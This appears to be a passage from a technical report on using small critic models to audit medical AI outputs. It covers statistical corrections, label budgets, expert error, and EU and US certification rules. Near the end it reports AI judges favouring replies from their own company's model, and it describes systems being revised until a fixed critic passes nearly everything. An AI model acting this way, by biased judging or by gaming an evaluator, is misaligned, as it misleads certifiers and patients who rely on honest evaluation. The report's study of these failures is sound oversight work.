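Now suppose the hospital uses the corrected test with the critic from Aali and colleagues. To favour the critic, assume that the system never fails, that critic labels are unlimited and that the hospital knows the critic's sensitivity exactly. The critic would flag 16.1% of this system's replies. It would flag 16.1591% of the replies from a system at the limit, since 0.161 + 0.591 × 0.001 = 0.161591. The test has to detect this difference of 0.0591 percentage points. For an even chance of passing, the safety margin in the threshold must be no larger than the difference:

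1.645 × 0.999 × √(0.161 × 0.839 / n₀) = 0.000591

Solving for n₀ gives

n₀ = (1.645 × 0.999)² × 0.161 × 0.839 / 0.000591² ≈ 1.04 million

For an even chance of passing, physicians would have to check about 1.04 million safe replies, roughly 350 times as many as without the critic, which would take about 35,000 hours. An 80% chance would require 2.4 million. (The error rates as originally printed give 1.44 million for an even chance.) Checking that many would make the critic pointless, because a million replies with no failure would already show a failure rate far below 0.1%.

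Almost all of these expert labels are needed to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely enough. If the hospital knew both error rates exactly, it would need no expert labels, and about 1.05 million critic verdicts would give it an even chance of passing.

An audit with a better critic would need fewer labels, but the critic would have to raise very few false alarms. By Feng and colleagues' condition, when failures are rare, even a critic that catches every failure saves labels only if its false-alarm rate is below roughly the failure rate. For a system that fails once in 2,000 replies, that means fewer than about one false alarm per 2,000 sound replies.

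The formula for the threshold is also less accurate when failures are rare, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses a normal approximation. With expert labels alone, an auditor using the same approximation would certify a system after 2,703 replies without a failure, about 10% fewer than the exact calculation requires.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method corrects the critic's flag rate without estimating its sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the critic's flag rate on a large set and add the average difference between the experts and the critic on a small labelled set:

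estimate = critic's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − critic's rate on the labelled set)

Suppose the critic flags 20% of 10,000 replies. On another 400, it flags 22% and the physicians judge 6% unsafe. The estimate is 20% + (6% − 22%) = 4%. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(V_d/n + V_c/N)

where V_d is the variance of the difference between expert and critic on a single reply, V_c is the variance of the critic's verdicts, and n and N are the sizes of the labelled and large sets. The interval is valid for large samples however bad the critic is, but a bad critic makes it wide. If 5% of replies were unsafe, an auditor using the critic from Aali and colleagues would need about three times as many expert labels as one who ignored the critic.

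Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the critic a weight λ, chosen from the data:

estimate = experts' rate + λ (critic's rate on the large set − critic's rate on the labelled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert labels. In the example, the best weight for a critic like the one from Aali and colleagues is about 0.2, so the estimate is 6% + 0.2 × (20% − 22%) = 5.6%. The best weight approaches zero as s − f approaches zero, so a poor critic does little harm to the estimate if there are enough labels to choose the weight well.

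Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many labels the tuned method saves. When the critic reads far more replies than the experts do, the saving is about the square of the correlation between critic and expert verdicts. For pass-or-flag verdicts this is

saving ≈ p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the critic's flag rate. The table applies the formula to the same two critics as before.

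| True failure rate | Saving, critic from Aali and colleagues | Saving, critic with 95% sensitivity and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31% | 76% |
| 5% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

For simple pass-or-flag verdicts and a random sample of expert labels, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples. The critic from Aali and colleagues is therefore useful for estimating a failure rate near 25%, even though it was worse than using no critic in the corrected test. Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods usually beat their own test. They still prefer their test for certification because it requires the auditor to measure the critic's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which helps in choosing a critic.

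### Choosing which outputs to check

An auditor can save more labels by using the critic to decide which outputs the experts read. If the critic from Aali and colleagues read a very large number of answers, 0.1% of them unsafe, it would flag about 16.2% of them. About 0.46% of the flagged answers would be unsafe, compared with 0.03% of the passed ones. If experts check a random sample from each group, the overall failure rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size:

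0.162 × 0.46% + 0.838 × 0.03% ≈ 0.1%

Neyman allocation, the most efficient design, divides the expert labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's failure rate. Here it assigns 43% of the labels to the flagged answers. Estimating the overall failure rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 10,000 labels, 35% fewer than the 15,400 needed with a simple random sample. The same critic saved 0.3% of the labels when the experts read answers at random.

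The estimate would still depend heavily on a few cases. Among those 10,000 labels, the experts would find, on average, about 20 unsafe answers in the flagged group and two in the passed group. Each unsafe answer in the passed group counts about four times as much as one in the flagged group, so finding one more or one fewer there would noticeably change the result.

Checking only the flagged answers would leave the failure rate largely unknown. Suppose a critic screens 100,000 answers, and experts read every answer it flags and find 75 unsafe. Without further assumptions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.075%, if every passed answer was safe, to 83.9%, if every passed answer was unsafe.

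Oversampling a small group can also make an audit less accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits with 200 expert labels. When they divided the labels equally among the groups, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample that ignored confidence. The error was 2.46 points when they divided the labels in proportion to group size and 2.41 with the ideal division.

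The ideal division depends on failure rates that the auditor doesn't know in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest a pilot in which experts check ten outputs from each group, then using the results to plan a second round. This works poorly for rare failures. If 0.1% of answers are unsafe, the pilot will almost certainly find none in either group, and the auditor will learn nothing about how to divide the remaining labels. The hospital would need a much larger pilot or evidence from an earlier audit.

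### Critics that abstain

An auditor can accept the critic's verdict only when its confidence is high and send everything else to an expert, instead of measuring the critic's errors afterwards. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the confidence threshold to limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

They run the critic on a labelled calibration set and record its verdict and an uncertainty score for each answer. For each possible cut-off on that score, they count how many verdicts the critic would give and how many of those are wrong, then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. If the limit is 5%, a cut-off with 5 errors in 200 verdicts is rejected because its bound is 5.2%, but one with 4 errors in 200 is acceptable because its bound is 4.5%. They choose the acceptable cut-off that lets the critic give the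 most verdicts.

In their system, a critic that is too uncertain to give a verdict searches the web and tries again, with a separate cut-off for the second attempt. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The critics had 4 to 14 billion parameters and checked answers to general-knowledge questions. With the error limit at 20%, the largest critic gave verdicts on about 45% of one set of questions without searching. A hospital would presumably want a much stricter limit.

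Badshah and colleagues' proof covers cut-offs fixed in advance, but their procedure tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the best, which may have passed by luck. They also report a more cautious version that corrects for this, but it can require many more accepted verdicts without an error. With a 5% limit, a single fixed pair needs 59 such verdicts, and an auditor who tries 10,000 pairs needs 238.

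The guarantee is also weak when failures are rare. If 0.1% of replies are unsafe, a critic can satisfy a 1% limit by confidently passing every reply, including the unsafe ones. The auditor therefore also needs to know how many of the unsafe replies the critic passes.

### When the system or its users change

All these methods assume that the calibration set resembles the outputs the critic judges in use. A random sample of current outputs does, but it may stop doing so when the developer updates the audited model, someone rewrites its instructions or different patients start using it. The correction formula still works if the failure rate changes, as long as the critic's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. These rates often change too, because a new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

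Suppose half of the flawed replies in the calibration set contain a wrong dose and half leave out important advice. The critic catches 90% of the wrong doses and 40% of the omissions, so its overall sensitivity is 65%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%. An update then eliminates the wrong doses, but 10% of replies now contain an omission. The critic flags

0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 10% = 13%

of the new replies. With the old error rates, the estimated failure rate is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10), or 5.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

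*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case with real models in which using one calibration set for both models made the judge's error larger. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at checking Gemma's answers, with a gap between s and f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the shared calibration set put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 that excluded Gemma's actual lead.

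Calibrating the correction separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, was too wide to be useful. The tuned prediction-powered method, also calibrated separately, correctly put Gemma ahead. It estimated the lead at 14.9 points, but its interval did not include the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring s − f for each audited model and checking whether the values differ. A large difference is a clear warning, but failing to find one does not prove that sharing a correction between models is safe. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models were not clearly different, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

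The hospital should therefore have physicians label a new random sample after every significant change, and a smaller one at regular intervals in case its patients or their questions have changed. It can rerun the critic on old labelled replies without new labels, but this only tests how the critic handles the old model's mistakes.

### When experts are wrong or disagree

The calculations so far assume that every expert label is correct. Choi and colleagues show that the correction formula also applies to experts. If experts wrongly reject a share f_E of sound outputs and catch a share s_E of flawed ones, their reported failure rate is on average f_E + (s_E − f_E)p.

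Even very good experts are not accurate enough to measure rare failures. Suppose 0.1% of replies are unsafe, and a physician catches 90% of them but wrongly rejects 1% of the safe ones. The physician would report a failure rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. In the check of 2,995 replies, the physician would wrongly reject about 30 from a perfectly safe system, so that system would almost never pass.

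A second physician could review each alleged failure, adding only about 30 readings. But if both physicians have to agree and each independently misses 10% of real failures, they will confirm only 81% of them. To make up for this, the hospital would have to check about 3,700 replies instead of 2,995. If the physicians tend to miss the same failures, having them read more replies will not reveal how many they miss.

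Expert mistakes also distort the critic's measured error rates. Of 3,000 replies, 3 would be truly unsafe, but the first physician would label about 33 unsafe, 30 of them wrongly. If the critic from Aali and colleagues made its mistakes independently of the physician's, it would flag only about 21% of those 33, so its sensitivity would appear to be 21% instead of 75%.

Expert errors matter less when failures are common, but they still increase the number of labels an audit needs. In Aali and colleagues' study, physicians' decisions about whether a text was safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.754. This implies that they disagreed on roughly 12% of texts, assuming the texts graded by several physicians had the same mix of safe and unsafe ones as the full set. If the physicians erred independently, each would be wrong about 6.5% of the time, and a system that truly failed 20% of the time would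 appear to fail 23.9% of the time. An audit would then need about 9,500 expert labels to have an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate was below 25%, compared with 440 if the experts made no errors.

The auditor can correct for expert error if a panel has carefully judged a separate set of cases, because these show how often a single expert is wrong. Choi and colleagues point out that without such a set or repeated labels, the auditor generally cannot recover the true failure rate from one uncertain label per output.

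Experts sometimes disagree on questions that have no settled answer. The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study, for example, rejected 48% and 30% of the same replies. If those rates held in a larger audit with a 40% limit on rejections, the system would fail by one clinician's judgements and pass by the other's, however many replies they read.

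## Could a regulator or certifier accept a critic's verdict?

A regulator could reasonably let a company use a critic to choose which outputs people read first, or to watch for changes once a product is in use. A critic with measured error rates could also support an application for approval. Its verdicts should not be the only evidence that a system is safe, because nobody knows how often the critic is wrong about that system's outputs unless experts have judged them too.

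### Four uses of a verdict

In *sorting*, the critic decides which outputs people read. If a hospital's physicians can read only 50 replies a day, letting even a mediocre critic choose them should catch more errors than choosing at random, so a certifier needs little proof before allowing it. The certifier needs more proof if physicians used to read every reply and now skip those the critic passes, because they no longer have a chance to catch the errors it misses before those reach patients. A hospital might call both arrangements triage, so a certifier should find out whether physicians have stopped reading replies they used to check.

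In *monitoring*, the critic checks every output after release and engineers track the share it flags. A jump from 15% to 20% is a good reason to investigate, even if the critic is not very accurate. A steady rate is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because an update may have introduced errors that the critic misses. A certifier could accept the critic as an alarm if experts also regularly read a random sample of outputs.

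A manufacturer could also submit a critic's verdicts as *supporting evidence*. It might have physicians grade 1,000 outputs and run the critic on 100,000 more, looking for drugs or patient groups with unusually many flags. Or it could combine the physicians' grades and the critic's verdicts in a statistical test like the one from Feng and colleagues. Either way, physicians have graded some of the outputs of the system under review, which limits how far the critic's errors can mislead anyone.

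Buckley and colleagues provide some evidence that a critic can support conclusions about AI systems. They used PrecepTron, their critic trained on physicians' scores, to rescore the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The new scores reproduced the headline findings, such as GPT-4 matching or outperforming physicians with conventional resources on diagnostic reasoning. But most of these findings are comparisons, which can still be right if the critic scores everyone too low by the same amount. Approval is more likely to depend on an absolute failure rate, which such a critic would get wrong.

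A manufacturer might submit a critic's verdicts as the *sole evidence* for its system, with at most some results showing that the critic did well on an earlier system. A certifier should refuse this, because a critic's error rates can differ greatly between audited models. The exception is a proof that Lean accepts, once a person has checked the formal statement.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar approach to AI in drug applications. It grades the risk of using a model by how much the model influences a decision, relative to other evidence, and by how serious a wrong decision would be. A critic's influence is low if it only picks replies for extra reading and highest if it supplies all the evidence.

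### What European law requires

In the European Union, an AI system that is a medical device has to comply with two laws. The first, the Medical Devices Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017), already applies. Manufacturers must justify how much clinical evidence their device needs and document how they verified, validated and tested its software. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must submit this documentation for review by a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has authorised to certify products. The regulation does not specify who or what must grade a device's test outputs, so a manufacturer may use a critic if it can convince the notified body that the grades are valid.

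The other law is the AI Act, which classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only the narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside this class. *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and its instructions for use to state that level and the metric. The Act leaves others to determine the level and the metric. A manufacturer that reported that 97% of outputs passed its critic would be giving a pass rate. To calculate accuracy from that rate, it would have to correct for the critic's errors, which requires expert labels.

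These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify where the device rules already protect patients equally well. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those devices, including those on accuracy.

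A critic built into a product might come under the Act. The 2026 regulation defines a safety component as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. A critic that holds back unsafe replies before patients see them seems to fit that definition. One that the manufacturer runs only during testing probably does not, because it is not part of the product, although the notified body can still question its results.

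Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, notified bodies can access a manufacturer's training and test data where they need it, and they can demand further tests. If they are not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, they must carry out their own. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from an association of notified bodies, points out that they may need independent data sets to do so. A notified body that wrote its own test cases could use its own small critic to grade thousands of outputs, with physicians checking a sample. Rerunning the manufacturer's critic would only confirm that the manufacturer had reported the critic's verdicts correctly.

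There may not be enough qualified notified bodies. Those that already certify medical devices can assess AI systems under the Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026, subject to conditions. That period ends about six months before the duties for devices begin, so the bodies will presumably need a separate designation by then.

Good verdicts from a critic would not replace clinical evidence. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, explains how the medical device rules and the AI Act fit together. According to a summary on Mondaq, the device rules alone govern clinical investigations, while the AI Act adds a requirement to validate accuracy and robustness. A critic could help show that discharge summaries are accurate, but not that patients do better because of them.

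Much of this may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). According to a June 2026 progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, the reform would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices and let manufacturers rely on more types of evidence. Both changes could affect critics.

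The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) put the full Parliament's vote in December 2026, earlier than the Council had expected. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the position the member states have adopted would lead to fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Testing companies earn money from such checks, but their concern is reasonable, because the less often outsiders test a system, the more its safety depends on the manufacturer's own tools.

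### What American rules require

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that manufacturers explain how they established the reference standard, keep test data separate from training data, and report results for relevant groups of patients. If a critic graded the test outputs, its verdicts would serve as the reference standard. An imitation-trained critic would be hard to defend in that role because it learned from another model's labels. A manufacturer would have a better case if physicians graded a random sample and the critic only extended their grading to more outputs.

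Separate FDA guidance, final since September 2025, covers software that manufacturers use in production or in their quality systems. Under this guidance, the manufacturer defines what the software is for, considers what would happen if it failed, tests it as thoroughly as the risk requires, and keeps a record. The guidance would probably apply to a company that monitors its own product with a critic. It calls for more rigorous testing if an error the critic misses could leave a safety problem undiscovered. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to validate measurement software before first use and, where appropriate, after changes.

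The FDA's programme for medical device development tools may suit small critics best. A developer can ask the FDA to *qualify* a tool, such as a questionnaire or a computer model, for a stated *context of use*. Any manufacturer can then use the tool in that context without justifying it again. For a critic, the context might be estimating how often a language model omits a current medication from an adult's English-language discharge summary. But manufacturers would use the critic on models that did not exist when the FDA examined it, so the context of use should require each manufacturer to check the critic against experts on a fresh sample of its own model's outputs.

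No regulator or notified body appears to have publicly accepted a learned critic's verdicts on another AI system as evidence of safety. It may have happened in private, since notified bodies do not publish the files they review. The closest precedent is probably AIM-NASH, a learned model that scores liver biopsies in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency qualified it in March 2025, and the FDA did so that December. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, and a pathologist still reviews its scores. Regulators will therefore accept a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect, at least when it learned one narrow task from experts and an expert supervises it.

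### How aviation and car makers qualify checking tools

Aircraft makers have long had to decide how far to trust software that checks other software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a company must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output. The companion standard DO-330 explains how. Checking tools face lighter requirements than tools that write code, because they can fail to detect an error but can't put one into the aircraft.

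These requirements become stricter if the company also relies on the tool to skip other work. For example, a tool that only replaces an engineer's search for divisions by zero in code needs the lowest of five qualification levels. If the company also uses the tool's clean report to justify dropping other tests, and the software is among the most critical, the tool needs the next level up. Even at the lowest level, the company has to write down what the tool must do and show that it does so in the environment where it will run.

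Car makers follow a similar rule in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. They consider whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely something else is to reveal the malfunction. A tool needs no qualification if a malfunction could do neither, or if later checks would almost certainly catch its mistakes. A tool that can miss errors that no later check would catch falls into the most demanding of three classes, and the company must qualify it, for example by testing it against its requirements.

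In both industries, the burden of proof depends on what people stop doing because of the tool. Certifiers could apply the same principle to critics, but they would have to adapt other parts of the standards. Engineers normally treat a wrong result from a checking tool as a fault to find and then fix or work around. But some misses are normal for a critic, so one that misses a quarter of unsafe texts is not malfunctioning. Its requirements would have to be statistical, such as catching at least 95% of omitted medications, and testing them would take a representative sample of real cases.

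### A critic for discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital wants a small critic to check discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. A language model drafts each summary from the patient's record. The critic reads the record and the draft, then passes or flags the draft.

The hospital first has to state the *intended use* precisely, for example that the critic flags drafts with a wrong or missing medication, allergy, diagnosis or follow-up appointment, for adults leaving general medical wards. "Checks summaries for errors" is too vague. The hospital also has to state what happens to drafts the critic passes. If a physician still reads every draft as carefully as before, a miss does no extra harm, and by the car makers' reasoning the critic needs no qualification. If passed drafts go out unread, no later check can catch the critic's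 misses, and it belongs in the most demanding class. If the hospital also drops the pharmacist's separate review because the critic looks at medications, it is using the critic to skip other work, and aviation applies stricter rules to tools used that way.

For the *reference standard*, two physicians could independently compare each draft summary with the record, without seeing the critic's verdict, and a third could settle disagreements. The physicians need to decide in advance whether a summary that repeats a mistake in the record counts as flawed. If it does, reading the record will not be enough, and they may have to ask the ward or the patient's pharmacy.

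The hospital should then count *misses by severity*. Suppose the physicians find 200 flawed drafts. (These figures are fictitious.)

| Worst error in the draft | Flawed drafts | Critic flags | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Moderate | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Severe | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 169 | 84.5% |

The critic missed six of the ten severe errors, although its overall figure looks respectable. With only ten cases, the true share of severe errors that it catches could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The critic would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them.

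Requiring the same evidence for each of five patient groups would be harder, because it would take 145 severe errors. If one draft in 500 contains a severe error, physicians would have to read about 72,500 drafts. A certifier would have to accept some planted errors, despite their weaknesses, or concentrate on the groups at greatest risk. Patients with long stays are an obvious choice because they have the longest records, and training made the critic from Aali and colleagues worse at the task with the longest inputs.

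Approval should cover one exact version of the critic. The hospital has to fix the model's parameters, the instructions, the cut-off, the software and hardware, and the rule for shortening records that are too long, because a change to any of these can change a verdict. The hospital could keep 500 old drafts with their verdicts and rerun the critic on them every month. If any verdict differs, something in the critic has changed.

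The hospital also needs a list of *triggers for re-testing* with new physician labels. The list should include changes to the drafting model or its instructions, a new record system, and any extension to new wards. A new drug or revised treatment guideline may also be a reason to re-test, because a locked critic stays the same as medicine changes. Monitoring may reveal another trigger, an unusual change in the share of drafts flagged. If the critic normally flags 15% of 2,000 drafts a week, the standard deviation of the weekly figure is about 0.8 percentage points, so a week at 18% is unlikely to be chance. A single severe error in a passed draft should also prompt a review. In the United States, the FDA can approve some of a manufacturer's changes to a device in advance, along with the tests they must pass, under a predetermined change control plan. A critic's triggers and tests could form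 part of such a plan.

### Is a small critic better evidence than a large one?

The main advantage of a small critic for a certifier is that outsiders can repeat the audit. Buckley and colleagues released PrecepTron together with 9,217 physician scores, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can rerun its verdicts and compare them with the physicians'. Grayzel paid $0.0016 per item to have a mid-sized open model grade proofs, and at that rate 100,000 verdicts would cost $160.

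Auditors have less control over models that run on a company's servers. Afrasyab could not use GPT-5.5 to grade ordinary HealthBench answers because OpenAI's input filter rejected every request. In the same study, Afrasyab had to replace one of the audited models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after reaching a usage limit 13 calls into a run of 100. A critic that runs on the auditor's own computer avoids both problems.

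A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. Publishing a fixed critic also lets a manufacturer revise its system until the critic passes nearly everything, whether or not the outputs have improved. A certifier can limit this by keeping its test cases secret or by using a second critic that the manufacturer has never seen. Secrecy makes the audit harder for others to repeat, so the certifier could publish each set of cases once it stops using them.

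Another objection is that nobody can see why a critic reached its verdict. This need not rule critics out, since regulators accepted AIM-NASH largely on its measured performance. But measured performance only shows how well a critic does on cases like those in the test, and it is hard to predict where a critic will fail without knowing how it works. A partial remedy is to make the critic quote the sentence it objects to and the line in the record that contradicts it. A physician can check the contradiction in seconds, even if it was not what led to the verdict. This helps only when the critic flags a problem, because a pass gives the physician nothing specific to check.

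An imitation-trained critic also depends on the company that supplied its teacher. If the company withdraws the teacher, the hospital can keep using the critic, but it cannot label new training data in the same way or investigate an odd verdict. The hospital should therefore keep the teacher's verdicts, instructions and version number. These records would let a later auditor look for bias in the labels, although they would not remove it.

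The hardest objection to answer is that the critic may miss kinds of error nobody has thought of. Physicians who read a random sample of passed drafts can put an upper limit on how common such misses are, but they may never see a kind that occurs once in 100,000 drafts. Physicians working without a critic also overlook rare errors, so the fair comparison is between the hospital with and without the critic, provided that its physicians remain as careful as they were before.

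### Physicians who defer to the critic

Human reviewers may become less careful when they can see a critic's verdict. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

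A pass from a critic could have a similar effect. Suppose physicians reading alone find 80% of flawed drafts, and the critic flags 75% of them. If the physicians confirm every correct flag and still find 80% of the flawed drafts that the critic passed, together they catch

75% + 25% × 80% = 95%

This is optimistic, because the errors the critic misses are probably harder for physicians to catch too. If physicians trust the critic and so catch only 10% of the errors in the drafts it passes, the total caught is 77.5%, and the hospital would have done better without the critic. The critic helps only if physicians still catch more than 20% of the errors it misses.

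The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, which researchers call automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, so the hospital could also have physicians record their own judgement before they see the critic's, at least for a random share of drafts. It could add drafts with known errors that the critic has passed, count how many of those errors the physicians find, and withdraw the drafts before anyone sends them. A certifier would then know how well the physicians and critic work together, which is more relevant to patients' safety than the critic's accuracy alone.

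### When the teacher and the audited model come from one company

EU law requires notified bodies to be independent of the manufacturers whose devices they assess, but it has no comparable rule about who supplied a critic's teacher. Suppose one company makes both the model that drafts the discharge summaries and the teacher whose verdicts trained the critic. The critic may then favour the drafting model's style or share its errors. The company could cause shared errors unintentionally, for example by training both large models on the same faulty medical text.

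Afrasyab tested large judges for this kind of favouritism. Four models from four companies each judged replies from all four. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, the analysis found that judges were more likely to approve replies from their own company's model, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Leaving out each model's own-company judge changed which model seemed least prone to overconfident answers.

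Afrasyab tested whether chance could explain the result by comparing the true pairing of judges and models with the other 23 possible pairings. The published p-value of 0.04 is about 1 in 24, which means the true pairing showed the strongest effect. This test could not have produced a lower p-value with only four models, but the evidence is still modest, and Afrasyab had not planned the analysis in advance.

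A certifier could treat verdicts from a critic made by the same company as the audited model as part of that company's own testing, but should not count them as outside confirmation. For outside confirmation, an auditor should choose the test cases, hold the experts' labels, and use a critic whose base model and teacher both come from other companies. The auditor also has to check that neither model learned from the audited company's models, and still needs experts to read a random sample that includes outputs the critic passed.

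If the only available critic comes from the company whose model is being audited, the certifier can test it for favouritism. Experts would label flawed outputs from that company's model and from a rival's, matched as closely as possible for type and severity of error. If the critic misses clearly more of the flaws in the outputs of its own company's model than in the rival's, the certifier has good reason to reject its verdicts.
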